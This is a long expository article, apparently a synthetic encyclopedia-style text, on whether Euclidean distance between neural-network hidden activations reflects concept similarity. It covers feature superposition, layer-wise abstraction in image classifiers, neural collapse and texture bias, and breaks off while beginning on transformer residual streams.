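# Euclidean distance between hidden activations as a measure of concept similarity

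## What the distance measures and what it assumes

Euclidean distance between hidden activations measures how similarly a neural network represents two inputs. A researcher gives the network two inputs, such as two photographs, records the numbers that one internal layer produces for each, and computes the straight-line distance between the two lists. Many researchers interpret a small distance as a sign that the inputs are conceptually similar, for instance that both photographs show dogs and not just the same amount of green. Methods that automatically sort image segments into concepts depend on this interpretation, as do methods that explain a prediction by pointing to its nearest examples.

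### Layers, activations and features

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel in three colours, and the last holds one score for each possible label, such as "leopard". The layers in between are the hidden layers, and the last of these is the penultimate layer. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), a paper on visualising activations, explains that without this function all the layers would collapse into a single linear transformation. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the outputs.

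An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. If a layer had two neurons, its vector would have two numbers and could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Real layers often have thousands of neurons, so their vectors can't be drawn this way, but the distance between two points is calculated in the same way. The space containing these points is the layer's activation space.

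A feature is a property of the input that a network computes, such as "has fur" or "is in German". A concept is a feature, or a group of features, that a person would recognise and name. Training favours whatever features improve the outputs, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that some of these correspond to no human concept. Usage varies between papers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, uses "feature" for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate in a network's internals.

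*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) argued that the activation space as a whole, rather than the individual neuron, holds most of the semantic information. Researchers now commonly treat a feature as a direction in that space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, the further an activation vector reaches along a "furriness" direction, the more strongly the layer represents the input as furry. Intuitively, distance can measure concept similarity because different cats score high on furriness, pointed ears and many other features, so their vectors land near one another and form a "cat" region.

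How well the distance reflects concept similarity depends on the layer. Lee and Vijayan (2023), in *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models*, summarise the usual view that in image networks, layers near the input encode simple, low-level features and layers near the output encode high-level ones, sometimes including features that people can interpret. Under this hierarchical-features assumption, deeper layers build more abstract features from the simpler ones in earlier layers. If this holds, two photographs of dogs in different poses should be far apart in an early layer and close together in a late one.

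### An early statement and a recent use

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used this distance to compare images in the 2012 paper that introduced their image classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's last hidden layer had 4,096 neurons. For each of five test images, they found the six training images whose activation vectors in that layer were nearest by Euclidean distance. They wrote that when two images have vectors with a small Euclidean separation, "the higher levels of the neural network consider them to be similar".

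"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" can be read as simply defining similarity according to the network as a small distance between activations. Its example images could also support a stronger reading, that the distance tracks what the images show. The retrieved images were generally not close to the test image pixel by pixel, and the retrieved dogs and elephants stood in a variety of poses, so the distance was not tracking raw pixels. It is harder to tell whether it was tracking the animal, because photographs of elephants also tend to have similar backgrounds. The paper presents the result as a qualitative illustration, with more examples in a supplement, and does not measure it quantitatively.

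In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) recorded activations from the layer immediately before the final classifier in two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2,048 numbers) and MobileNetV2 (1,280 numbers). They chose this layer because deeper layers "tend to encode richer features". Using 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars, they found that images of the same class were closer together than images of different classes, and that cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars. Euclidean, cosine and Mahalanobis distance all gave this order in both networks.

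Ponde and colleagues call their findings "indicative rather than conclusive", which seems right. They plot the distances without discussing their size. The networks had also learned to tell all three classes apart, and the final classifier computes its answer directly from this layer, so training nearly requires some separation there. The cat–dog–car ordering is more interesting because the labels don't specify it. But the reference list gives one public collection for cats and dogs and another for cars, so the animal photographs probably also share a style, and the experiment cannot separate that from what cats and dogs share as animals.

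Two further comparisons in the paper used a statistical divergence instead of a distance to compare each image's pattern of activity across neurons with the average pattern of a reference set. Photographs of Turkish roads differed clearly from the average for Indian roads, but standing cats fit the average for sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did. The measure was sensitive to scenery but hardly at all to pose, although a person would find both differences obvious. A measure of this kind gives some differences much more weight than others, and the network determines those weights.

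### Three ways to compare two vectors

Let $a$ and $b$ be the activation vectors of two inputs in a layer with $d$ neurons. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences:

$$D(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}(a_j-b_j)^2}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The formula multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

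$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors. The Euclidean distance between (3, 4) and (6, 8) is 5, but their cosine similarity is 1 because they point in the same direction. Many papers subtract the cosine similarity from 1 to get a "cosine distance".

Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after each direction is rescaled by how much the data vary along it. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, a table of how much the neurons' activations vary singly and together, the formula is

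$$D_M(a,b)=\sqrt{(a-b)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-b)}$$

A difference of 4 along a direction in which inputs typically vary by 4 then counts the same as a difference of 1 along a direction in which they vary by 1. The distance also depends on which data are used to compute $\Sigma$. Ponde and colleagues use the variation within classes, which shrinks distances along any direction in which members of the same class differ. The measure therefore uses the class labels, so its agreement with the other two is weaker evidence than it appears.

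Athreya and Rosen use cosine distance by default because learned representations carry meaning mainly in a vector's direction, and because Euclidean distances bunch together in spaces with many dimensions. They recommend Euclidean distance where activation sizes are bounded, and Mahalanobis distance where features are correlated or spread unevenly. The argument about dimensions is doubtful because, for vectors of equal length, squared Euclidean distance is a fixed multiple of cosine distance (exactly twice it when that length is 1), so the two rank every pair identically and bunch together under the same conditions.

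### What the squared distance adds up

What Euclidean distance counts follows from the idea that features are directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) writes an activation vector as a sum, with each feature's value multiplying a vector that belongs to that feature. This vector sets two things, as *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) makes explicit: the direction of the feature and the strength with which the layer encodes it. It helps to separate them. Let $u_i$ be a direction of length 1, $s_i$ the scale of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ the value of the feature for input $x$. Then

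$$a(x)=\sum_i s_i\,f_i(x)\,u_i$$

Subtract the vector for a second input $y$, and write $\Delta_i$ for the difference $f_i(x)-f_i(y)$. If the directions are all perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of what remains:

$$D^2=\sum_i s_i^2\,\Delta_i^2$$

Each feature that differs between the two inputs adds its squared difference times its squared scale to the squared distance. The sum does not distinguish abstract features from trivial ones.

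Suppose a layer encodes two features of a photograph, "dog" with scale 2 and "outdoors" with scale 3. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and each photograph shows either a dog or a cat. The table lists the distances from a photograph of a dog outdoors to the other photographs, first with these scales and then with the scales swapped.

| Distance from a dog outdoors to | "Dog" 2, "outdoors" 3 | "Dog" 3, "outdoors" 2 |
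|---|---|---|
| a dog indoors | 3 | 2 |
| a cat outdoors | 2 | 3 |
| a cat indoors | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The cat outdoors is nearer than the dog indoors with the first pair of scales, but farther with the second. In both cases, the layer encodes "dog" perfectly, and a simple classifier applied to the layer would never confuse the two animals.

Cosine similarity gives the same order as before. Under the original scales, it is 0.83 with the cat outdoors and 0.55 with the dog indoors. If all four kinds of photograph are equally common and $\Sigma$ is computed from all of them together, Mahalanobis distance cancels the scales. This removes the bias towards "outdoors" and makes the cat outdoors and the dog indoors equally distant.

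How common a feature is matters too. Over many random pairs of inputs, the average of $\Delta_i^2$ is twice the variance of the feature, so with perpendicular directions the share of the distance due to feature $i$ (its fraction of the average squared distance) is

$$\frac{s_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_i)}{\sum_j s_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_j)}$$

In the example, with each feature present half the time, "dog" has a share of 4/13, or 31%, and "outdoors" has 69%. Rare features need a larger scale to reach the same share. A feature present in one input out of a hundred needs about five times the scale of an evenly split one. Many minor features can also outweigh a major one. Twenty features of scale 1 that all differ add 20 to the squared distance, while a single differing feature of scale 3 adds 9.

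Real feature directions are often not perpendicular. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if it lets their directions overlap, which is the superposition of the 2022 paper's title. The price, as Beckmann and Queloz explain, is interference: activating one feature also slightly activates others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two different features can even have almost the same direction while both remain readable, unless the lengths of the vectors that write and read them stay close to 1. With $\theta_{ij}$ for the angle between two directions, the squared distance gains a second sum:

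$$D^2=\sum_i s_i^2\,\Delta_i^2+2\sum_{i<j}s_i s_j\,\Delta_i\Delta_j\cos\theta_{ij}$$

The extra terms matter only when two inputs differ in both features of a pair. If "dog" and "outdoors" are at 60 degrees instead of 90, with scales 2 and 3, a dog outdoors is still 3 from a dog indoors and 2 from a cat outdoors. Its distance to a cat indoors grows from 3.6 to 4.4, because the two differences now point partly the same way. The distance between a dog indoors and a cat outdoors falls from 3.6 to 2.6, because the differences partly cancel. If overlapping features also tend to occur together, part of the average distance comes from them jointly, and no single feature has a well-defined share of it.

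Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, measure contributions of this kind in real networks. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Then they subtract one direction's contribution from one image of a pair, do the same for the other image, and record the change in the similarity score. In one test, they used collages of four small pictures so that they knew which concepts each collage contained. Removing shared concepts from one collage in a pair lowered the Euclidean similarity in 86% to 95% of pairs, depending on how much the collages differed. The formula predicts a drop because the removal changes the difference in a shared feature from zero to the feature's full value.

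A linear regression on these changes also predicted the similarity scores of new pairs, explaining over 87% of the variance for both cosine and Euclidean similarity. A good fit is partly to be expected, because the changes come from the similarity function itself. The directions are also in some doubt, because researchers still debate, as Beckmann and Queloz note, whether sparse autoencoders find the features a network actually uses.

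The sum-of-features formula does not determine a distance. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the formula still holds after any invertible linear change of the activation space. For example, if the space and its feature vectors are stretched along one axis, every feature keeps its value, but distances between activations can change. Only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve all distances, while cosine similarity between two directions is also preserved under uniform rescaling. Evidence that features are directions is therefore not evidence about which inputs are near one another.

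Some of these stretches don't change a network's behaviour. For example, if a neuron replaces negative sums with zero, doubling every term in its sum and halving every weight that leads out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged but quadruples the neuron's contribution to the squared distance. Yao and colleagues derive a similar freedom for parts of language models and conclude that a quantity which can change in this way is not a property of the function the network computes. They accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that its geometry is a fact about that network. But they argue that anyone who claims more than that has to show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

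### Three conditions

Reading a small distance as conceptual similarity requires three things:

1. The layer encodes the high-level features.
2. Those features make up most of the distance.
3. Inputs with nearby activations really share the features.

The hierarchical-features assumption is only that the layer encodes the feature. A researcher can test this by training a simple classifier to try to recover the feature from the layer's activations. If the classifier succeeds, that does not show how much the feature contributes to the distance. In the dog and cat example, the same classifier succeeds under both pairs of scales, but the nearest neighbour changes.

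Ponde and colleagues found that a conceptual difference between texts can contribute very little to the distance between their activations. They averaged the final-layer activations of each sentence in two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, and divided the cosine distance between two groups of sentences by the average distance within a group. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio was 1.41 and 1.49 in the two models when they compared sentences on computer science with lines of Shakespeare, but only 1.01 in both when they compared hateful with non-hateful tweets.

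Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1, so these ratios convert into fractions of the squared distance. If the ratios compare averages over pairs of sentences, the difference between the group averages accounts for 29% and 33% of the squared distance between a computer-science sentence and a line of Shakespeare, once the vectors have length 1. For the tweets, it accounts for about 1%. Even for text as different as computer science and Shakespeare, roughly two-thirds of the squared distance comes from variation among sentences of the same kind.

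Ponde and colleagues take the result for tweets to suggest that the models do not already encode a clear distinction between hateful and other speech. The ratio cannot establish this, because a layer that encoded "hateful" cleanly but at a small scale would give the same number. The researchers also compared how the two groups spread out around their averages and found a marginal difference in one model and no significant difference in the other, but that test would also miss a small, consistent shift along one direction. Only a classifier trained on the activations could distinguish a missing feature from a faint one. They acknowledge that poor separation does not make classification impossible.

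When feature directions are perpendicular, a small distance limits how much two inputs can differ in each feature. No term in the sum can exceed the total, so two inputs at distance $D$ can differ in feature $i$ by at most $D/s_i$. If "dog" has scale 2, for example, any photograph less than 2 away from a dog outdoors must also activate the "dog" feature. This limit does not hold when the directions overlap. If the cosine between "dog" and "outdoors" is 0.95, a dog indoors and a cat outdoors are only 1.3 apart, although they differ in both features.

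Two images can match perfectly in the network's features and still show different concepts, because the match only guarantees similarity in what the network computes. A feature that responds to every dog in a test set may also respond to a patch of fur-like texture, or to an image that someone has constructed to activate it. Collections of ordinary photographs seldom include such images, so nearest neighbours drawn from them can look convincing even when the features don't correspond to concepts.

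## How abstraction changes with depth in image classifiers

The classic evidence for the hierarchical-features assumption comes from convolutional networks, a family of image classifiers that includes AlexNet (Krizhevsky et al., 2012). A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Researchers first studied what each layer encodes by examining what single channels respond to and how well a simple classifier can recover the labels from the layer. Later work looked at which images are neighbours in each layer, which also depends on how much each feature contributes to the distance.

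### What each layer encodes

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet and developed a way to show what activates a channel. They kept one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to pixels. The resulting picture shows which structures in the image caused the activation. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each channel in a random sample of channels. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh patterns. Layer 4 responded to parts typical of a class, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects in varied poses.

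People wrote these descriptions by looking at the pictures, and the review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) lists this subjectivity as a major limitation of visualisation. For example, the image patches that most activated one layer 5 channel seemed to have little in common. The reconstructed pictures showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background, so the layer of "entire objects" also encoded scenery.

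Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, rescaled and rotated five photographs and plotted the Euclidean distance between each altered photograph's activation vector and the original's. Small changes had a large effect on this distance in layer 1. The effect was weaker in layer 7, the last hidden layer, where the distance grew roughly in proportion to the amount of shifting or rescaling. This result is expected under the hierarchical-features assumption. But the test did not include distances between different objects, so it doesn't establish that a shifted photograph of a dog stays nearer to the original than a photograph of a cat does.

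Another test by Zeiler and Fergus suggests that some abstract properties fade again near the output. They covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs facing the camera and checked whether the activations changed in the same way for every dog. In layer 5, covering an eye or the nose produced more consistent changes than covering random patches. In layer 7, the difference had almost disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds instead, for which the general idea of an eye is of little use. The test used only five dogs, so it is weak evidence.

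Zeiler and Fergus (2014) compared layers by training a simple classifier on the activations of each one. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories that is separate from the network's training data, accuracy rose from 24.6% with layer 1 to 51.3% with layer 4 and 71.7% with layer 7. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, developed this test into a general method. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of one layer's activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. Researchers train the probe separately, so it has no effect on the network. A later layer cannot contain more information about the label than the layers that feed it, so when a probe succeeds only in late layers, the network must have rearranged the information into a form that a weighted sum can use.

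In ResNet-50, a classifier built from 16 successive blocks, the probe's error on ImageNet was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last. Part of this fall could be due to the probe having more inputs at later blocks. Alain and Bengio reduced each channel to a single number, which gave the probe 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so depth itself mattered. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training, so the error can fall without learning.

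In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) named channels automatically. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, and sorted the concepts into colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each channel, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then divided the area where these regions overlapped a labelled concept by the total area the two covered. A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they report that the ordering of the networks they compared did not depend on it.

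The automatic labels were weakest in the early layers. People accepted 37% of them in AlexNet's first layer and 71% in its fifth. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, therefore also gives counts based on descriptions that some people wrote and others confirmed. These counts come from a version of AlexNet trained to classify scenes such as kitchens.

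| Channels that respond to | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colours | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| textures | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| materials | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| parts | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| all with a confirmed description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

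Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 describable channels in layer 1 but only 35 of the 194 in layer 5, where objects make up 59%. This is good evidence for the hierarchical-features assumption. But layer 5 still represents simple features, and each of those 35 channels adds to the distance between two images.

The number of object detectors in a network depends on the training task as well as on depth. Bau and colleagues also examined networks trained without human labels, for example to restore the colours of grey photographs. The last convolutional layer of these networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

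You can infer little about the distances between a layer's activations from its number of concept detectors. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activation space of AlexNet's fifth layer, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost. Rotations also preserve distances, so two layers can have identical distances between all images while one has five times as many concept detectors as the other.

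### When images of the same kind become neighbours

For *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues recorded the activations of 90,000 ImageNet images, 300 from each of 300 categories, throughout ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers of weights. In each layer, they found the 30 nearest neighbours of every image by Euclidean distance and calculated what fraction of them belonged to that image's category. If the neighbours were chosen at random, about 1 in 300 would belong to it.

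This fraction stayed near zero through most of the network and was only 0.10 by layer 142, then rose to 0.72 in the few remaining layers. Between layers 10 and 142, adjacent layers shared about 95% of their neighbours, so it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them. At layer 142, 45% of the neighbours changed in a single layer. Ten other networks, from four families of architecture, showed the same late jump. Doimo and colleagues compare it to nucleation, the sudden appearance of an ordered phase in a liquid.

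Layer 142 ends the second-last stage of ResNet-152. At the end of the same stage in ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probe already picked the right label out of 1,000 for 49% of images. So a network of this type can encode the category well enough for a probe to identify it while most of an image's nearest neighbours still belong to other categories. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the networks differ and the probe received one number per channel, whereas the distance at layer 142 covers every position in the image, roughly 200,000 numbers in all. The difference in inputs may explain much of the discrepancy, since an unpooled distance also depends on where things are in the picture.

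The last steps of ResNet-152 support this reading. The fraction of an image's neighbours that were also its neighbours at the output rose from 0.35 in layer 151, the last convolutional layer, to 0.73 in layer 152. Layer 152 has no weights and only averages each channel over all positions. Discarding the positions was thus enough to replace 39% of the neighbours, so a large part of the distance in layer 151 came from layout. Distances in the two layers are therefore very different measures of similarity.

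#### From two peaks to hundreds

Nearest neighbours describe the immediate surroundings of an image. To find larger groups, Doimo and colleagues estimated how densely the images were packed in each region of the activation space, using the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours. If the neighbours are close, the density is high. The procedure then works as follows:

1. An image is a density peak if it has a higher density than all its $k$ neighbours and is not itself among the neighbours of any denser image.
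2. Every other image joins the same peak as its nearest neighbour of higher density.
3. Where two peaks meet, the densest point on the border is the saddle, like the pass between two mountains.
4. Two peaks merge if the lower one does not rise far enough above the saddle to rule out chance.

With $\rho_\alpha$ for the density of peak $\alpha$ and $\rho_{\alpha\beta}$ for the density of its saddle with peak $\beta$, they merged the two if

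$$\log\rho_\alpha-\log\rho_{\alpha\beta}<2Z\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k+1)}}$$

where $Z$ sets the level of confidence. With $k=30$ and $Z=1$, for example, a peak has to be about twice as dense as the saddle to survive. The procedure uses no category labels, so any match between the peaks and the categories comes from the distances.

At the input, the images formed two large peaks, one of mostly light pictures and one of mostly dark ones. By layer 34, there was only one peak. In that layer, a few very plain images, such as dots or blobs on uniform backgrounds, were near almost every other image. One of them was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. We can therefore infer almost nothing about what a photograph shows from its being near such an image in layer 34.

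Two large peaks appeared again by layer 97, this time roughly for animals and artefacts, and at layer 142 they still contained 97% of the images. They then broke up in an order that followed the semantic hierarchy. Layer 145 had peaks for groups such as arachnids, four-wheeled vehicles and some fluffy breeds of dog. By layer 148 there were many more peaks, some for groups such as birds or ships and others for single categories such as piggy banks. From layer 152 there was about one peak per category.

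The two large peaks only partly separated animals from artefacts. Doimo and colleagues scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance-level grouping and 1 for a perfect one. At layer 142, the score for animals and artefacts was 0.22. If both peaks and both groups were equal in size, about 73% of the images would be in the right peak, compared with 50% by chance. The score for single categories rose from 0 at layer 142 to 0.55 near the output.

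Doimo and colleagues joined the peaks for animal categories at the output in order of the density of the saddles between them. The resulting tree separated mammals from other animals, then dogs from other mammals, and placed similar breeds of dog side by side. The training labels do not specify that a keeshond is more like a Samoyed than like a lizard, but the resemblance is visible in the photographs. Because related animals tend to look alike, the tree may reflect shared appearance as much as shared kind.

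How sudden the transition looks depends on the data and the measure. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, same-category neighbours increased more gradually. On ImageNet, linear centred kernel alignment, a common measure that compares the overall arrangement of points in two layers, rose steadily from the early layers on. Doimo and colleagues explain that such measures reflect the broad division into animals and artefacts, which forms early, while their own measure changes only when close neighbours change. A small distance in a middle layer can therefore indicate, at best, that two images belong to the same broad kind, which also matters for methods that group image segments by their activations in such a layer.

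### Neural collapse

If researchers keep training a classifier after it has learned to label every training image correctly, the distances in its penultimate layer can become extremely simple. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described this tendency and called it neural collapse. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven image collections, including ImageNet, and continued well past the point at which the training error had practically vanished. As training went on, they observed four trends:

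- The activation vectors of each class converged to a single point, the class centre.
- The class centres became equally distant from their common average and equally spaced from one another.
- The weights that the final classifier uses for each class came to point in the same direction as the centre of that class.
- The network's decision came to match that of a simpler rule, which assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre by Euclidean distance.

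The spacing follows from a short calculation. Place the common average of $K$ class centres at the origin and rescale the centres $m_1,\dots,m_K$ to length 1. Their sum is then zero, and if every pair has the same cosine $c$, the squared length of the sum is

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_i m_i\Big\rVert^2=K+K(K-1)\,c$$

so $c=-1/(K-1)$. The squared distance between any two centres is therefore

$$\lVert m_i-m_j\rVert^2=2-2c=\frac{2K}{K-1}$$

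For two classes, the distance between the class centres is 2, because they sit on opposite sides of the origin. For ten classes it is 1.49, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is about 1.415, barely more than the 1.414 between perpendicular unit vectors.

In a fully collapsed network, the distance between two images is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1.415 if they don't. A tabby cat is as far from a Siamese cat, which is a separate ImageNet class, as it is from a truck. The distance therefore shows only whether the network gives two images the same label, which is simpler to check by reading the labels directly.

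The share of the distance makes this more precise. Papyan and colleagues split the total variation of the activations into a part between classes, $\Sigma_B$, and a part within classes, $\Sigma_W$. Writing $\mathrm{tr}$ for the sum of the variances along all directions, the share due to class membership is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_B)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W)}$$

The share of the average squared distance that comes from differences between classes approaches 100% as the variation within classes disappears. But suppose that 500 of the $K = 1{,}000$ classes are animals. The average of the animal centres then differs so little from the average of the others that "animal" accounts for only $1/(K-1)$ of the average squared distance, or about 0.1%. Any other division of the classes into two halves would account for the same share. "Animal" would therefore have almost no influence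 on the distance, even though a linear probe could identify animals without error by learning a separate response to each of the 1,000 centres.

#### How far real networks collapse

According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), the characteristics of neural collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and then strengthen gradually. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that how strong they become depends on the network's size and training. The theory of neural collapse assumes one correct label for each input, which next-word training does not provide.

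Papyan and colleagues chose conditions that favour collapse. They gave every class the same number of images and did not use data augmentation, the common practice of showing the network randomly cropped or mirrored copies. Training without these copies makes the training set easier to memorise. Their ImageNet networks were also less accurate than those normally used. Their ResNet-152 classified 64.45% of test images correctly, whereas the much smaller standard ResNet-50 reaches 76.13% in Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Papyan and colleagues report that accuracy usually improved during the terminal phase, but it fell in two of their three ImageNet networks.

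Other networks never come near the terminal phase. Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet still misclassified 35.1% of its training images. The original AlexNet, which Krizhevsky and colleagues used to retrieve nearest neighbours in 2012, therefore probably still had plenty of variation within each class, which may be why those neighbours looked informative.

The standard ResNet-152 that Doimo and colleagues examined had not collapsed completely either. Even for training images, where collapse should be strongest, an average of only about 72% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its category, whereas all 30 would in a collapsed network. Equal spacing is also hard to reconcile with the tree of animal categories and with the finding of Ponde and colleagues that cats and dogs are nearer to each other than to cars.

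Collapse is weaker still on images the network has not seen. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that ResNet-18, a small member of the same family, collapsed on the training images of CIFAR-10 but not on the test images. In several settings, networks that collapsed more on the training set performed worse on test images or on new tasks. The difference between training and new images matters because researchers usually want to compare new ones. The same distance in the same layer can mean something different for two new images than for two training images.

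The distance is useful for judging similarity between classes because collapse is incomplete. The resemblance between cats and dogs appears as a departure from equal spacing, and further training tends to shrink such departures.

### Class similarity during training

Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tracked how the similarities between classes develop during training. They calculated the cosine similarity between the final classifier's weights for every pair of classes, rather than distances between activation vectors. This requires no images, so researchers can repeat it throughout training with little computation. If the class weights point towards the class centres, as they do under neural collapse, these similarities also describe the angles between the centres.

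Filus and Żarski compared the results with WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, so that "dog" and "cat" both lie under "carnivore". Two classes count as more similar when fewer links separate them. In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, a newer type of network that splits an image into patches, similarity first rose rapidly, then went through a period of refinement and finally stabilized, though the two types differed clearly in how this happened. Filus and Żarski also found that training refined the networks' mistakes as well as reducing their number.

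This supports the view that networks learn relations between classes that aren't in the labels, but it shows little about how much those relations affect the distance. Filus and Żarski rescale each table of similarities to run from 0 to 1 before comparing the two. A nearly collapsed network, in which all classes are almost equally far apart, could therefore score as well as one with large differences between close and distant classes, as long as the pattern was the same. Their main score, the cosine similarity between the two tables, also needs a baseline, because two tables of independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75.

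Agreement with WordNet also doesn't show that a network has learned more than surface properties. Species that are close in the hierarchy often share fur, feathers or a typical background, so a network that detected only such properties would still show some agreement.

### Shape or texture

Geirhos and colleagues tested how much image classifiers rely on texture rather than shape to recognize objects. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the texture of another, to produce 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. The table shows how often each chose the shape's category, as a percentage of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

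| | Chose the shape |
|---|---|
| people | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue. There were many of these because some images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. The difference is still large, and it cannot come from an inability to recognise the original objects or textures, because Geirhos and colleagues used only originals that all four networks had classified correctly.

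This result casts doubt on calling late features "high-level". A channel that responds to dogs in every pose, like the ones in Zeiler and Fergus's layer 5, might be responding to fur, which looks much the same in every pose. The tree of animals that Doimo and colleagues found could also arise from fur, scales and feathers. A network whose late layers detect texture could still classify images well. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 that keep its full depth but in which each final feature depends on only a small patch of the image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, the network cannot combine parts into a whole object, but the right label was still among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images.

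Geirhos and colleagues recorded only the networks' answers, but those answers can indicate distances between activations. As a network approaches neural collapse, its answer increasingly matches the class whose centre is nearest to the image's activation. If such a network labels the cat with elephant skin "elephant", as ResNet-50 did, the image's activation is nearer to the elephant centre than to any cat centre. Someone who used that distance to measure conceptual similarity would conclude that the picture shows something like an elephant.

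The bias toward texture may come from the training images rather than from depth or architecture. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape in 81% of cases, compared with 22% for the standard network. Its top-five accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 82.6%, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely mainly on shape or texture, and a layer's depth does not determine which one dominates. The four networks in the table are convolutional designs from 2012 to 2015, and newer models may well differ. To interpret distances in a newer model as similarity between objects, a researcher would have to repeat the cue-conflict test on it, preferably measuring the distances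 as well as the answers.

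## How abstraction changes with depth in language models

A language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each token and pass information between these vectors in every layer. The hierarchical-features assumption is harder to apply to transformers than to image classifiers, because each layer adds to the vectors instead of replacing them, and because the last layers must prepare the prediction of the next token, which may have little to do with what the text is about.

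### A running total

Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the vector of the last token of text $x$ after layer $\ell$. The layer computes an update $g_\ell(x)$ and adds it to the vector it received:

$$h_\ell(x)=h_{\ell-1}(x)+g_\ell(x)$$

Write $\Delta h_\ell$ and $\Delta g_\ell$ for the differences between two texts, and $D_\ell$ for their distance after layer $\ell$. Then

$$D_\ell^2=D_{\ell-1}^2+\lVert\Delta g_\ell\rVert^2+2\,\Delta h_{\ell-1}\cdot\Delta g_\ell$$

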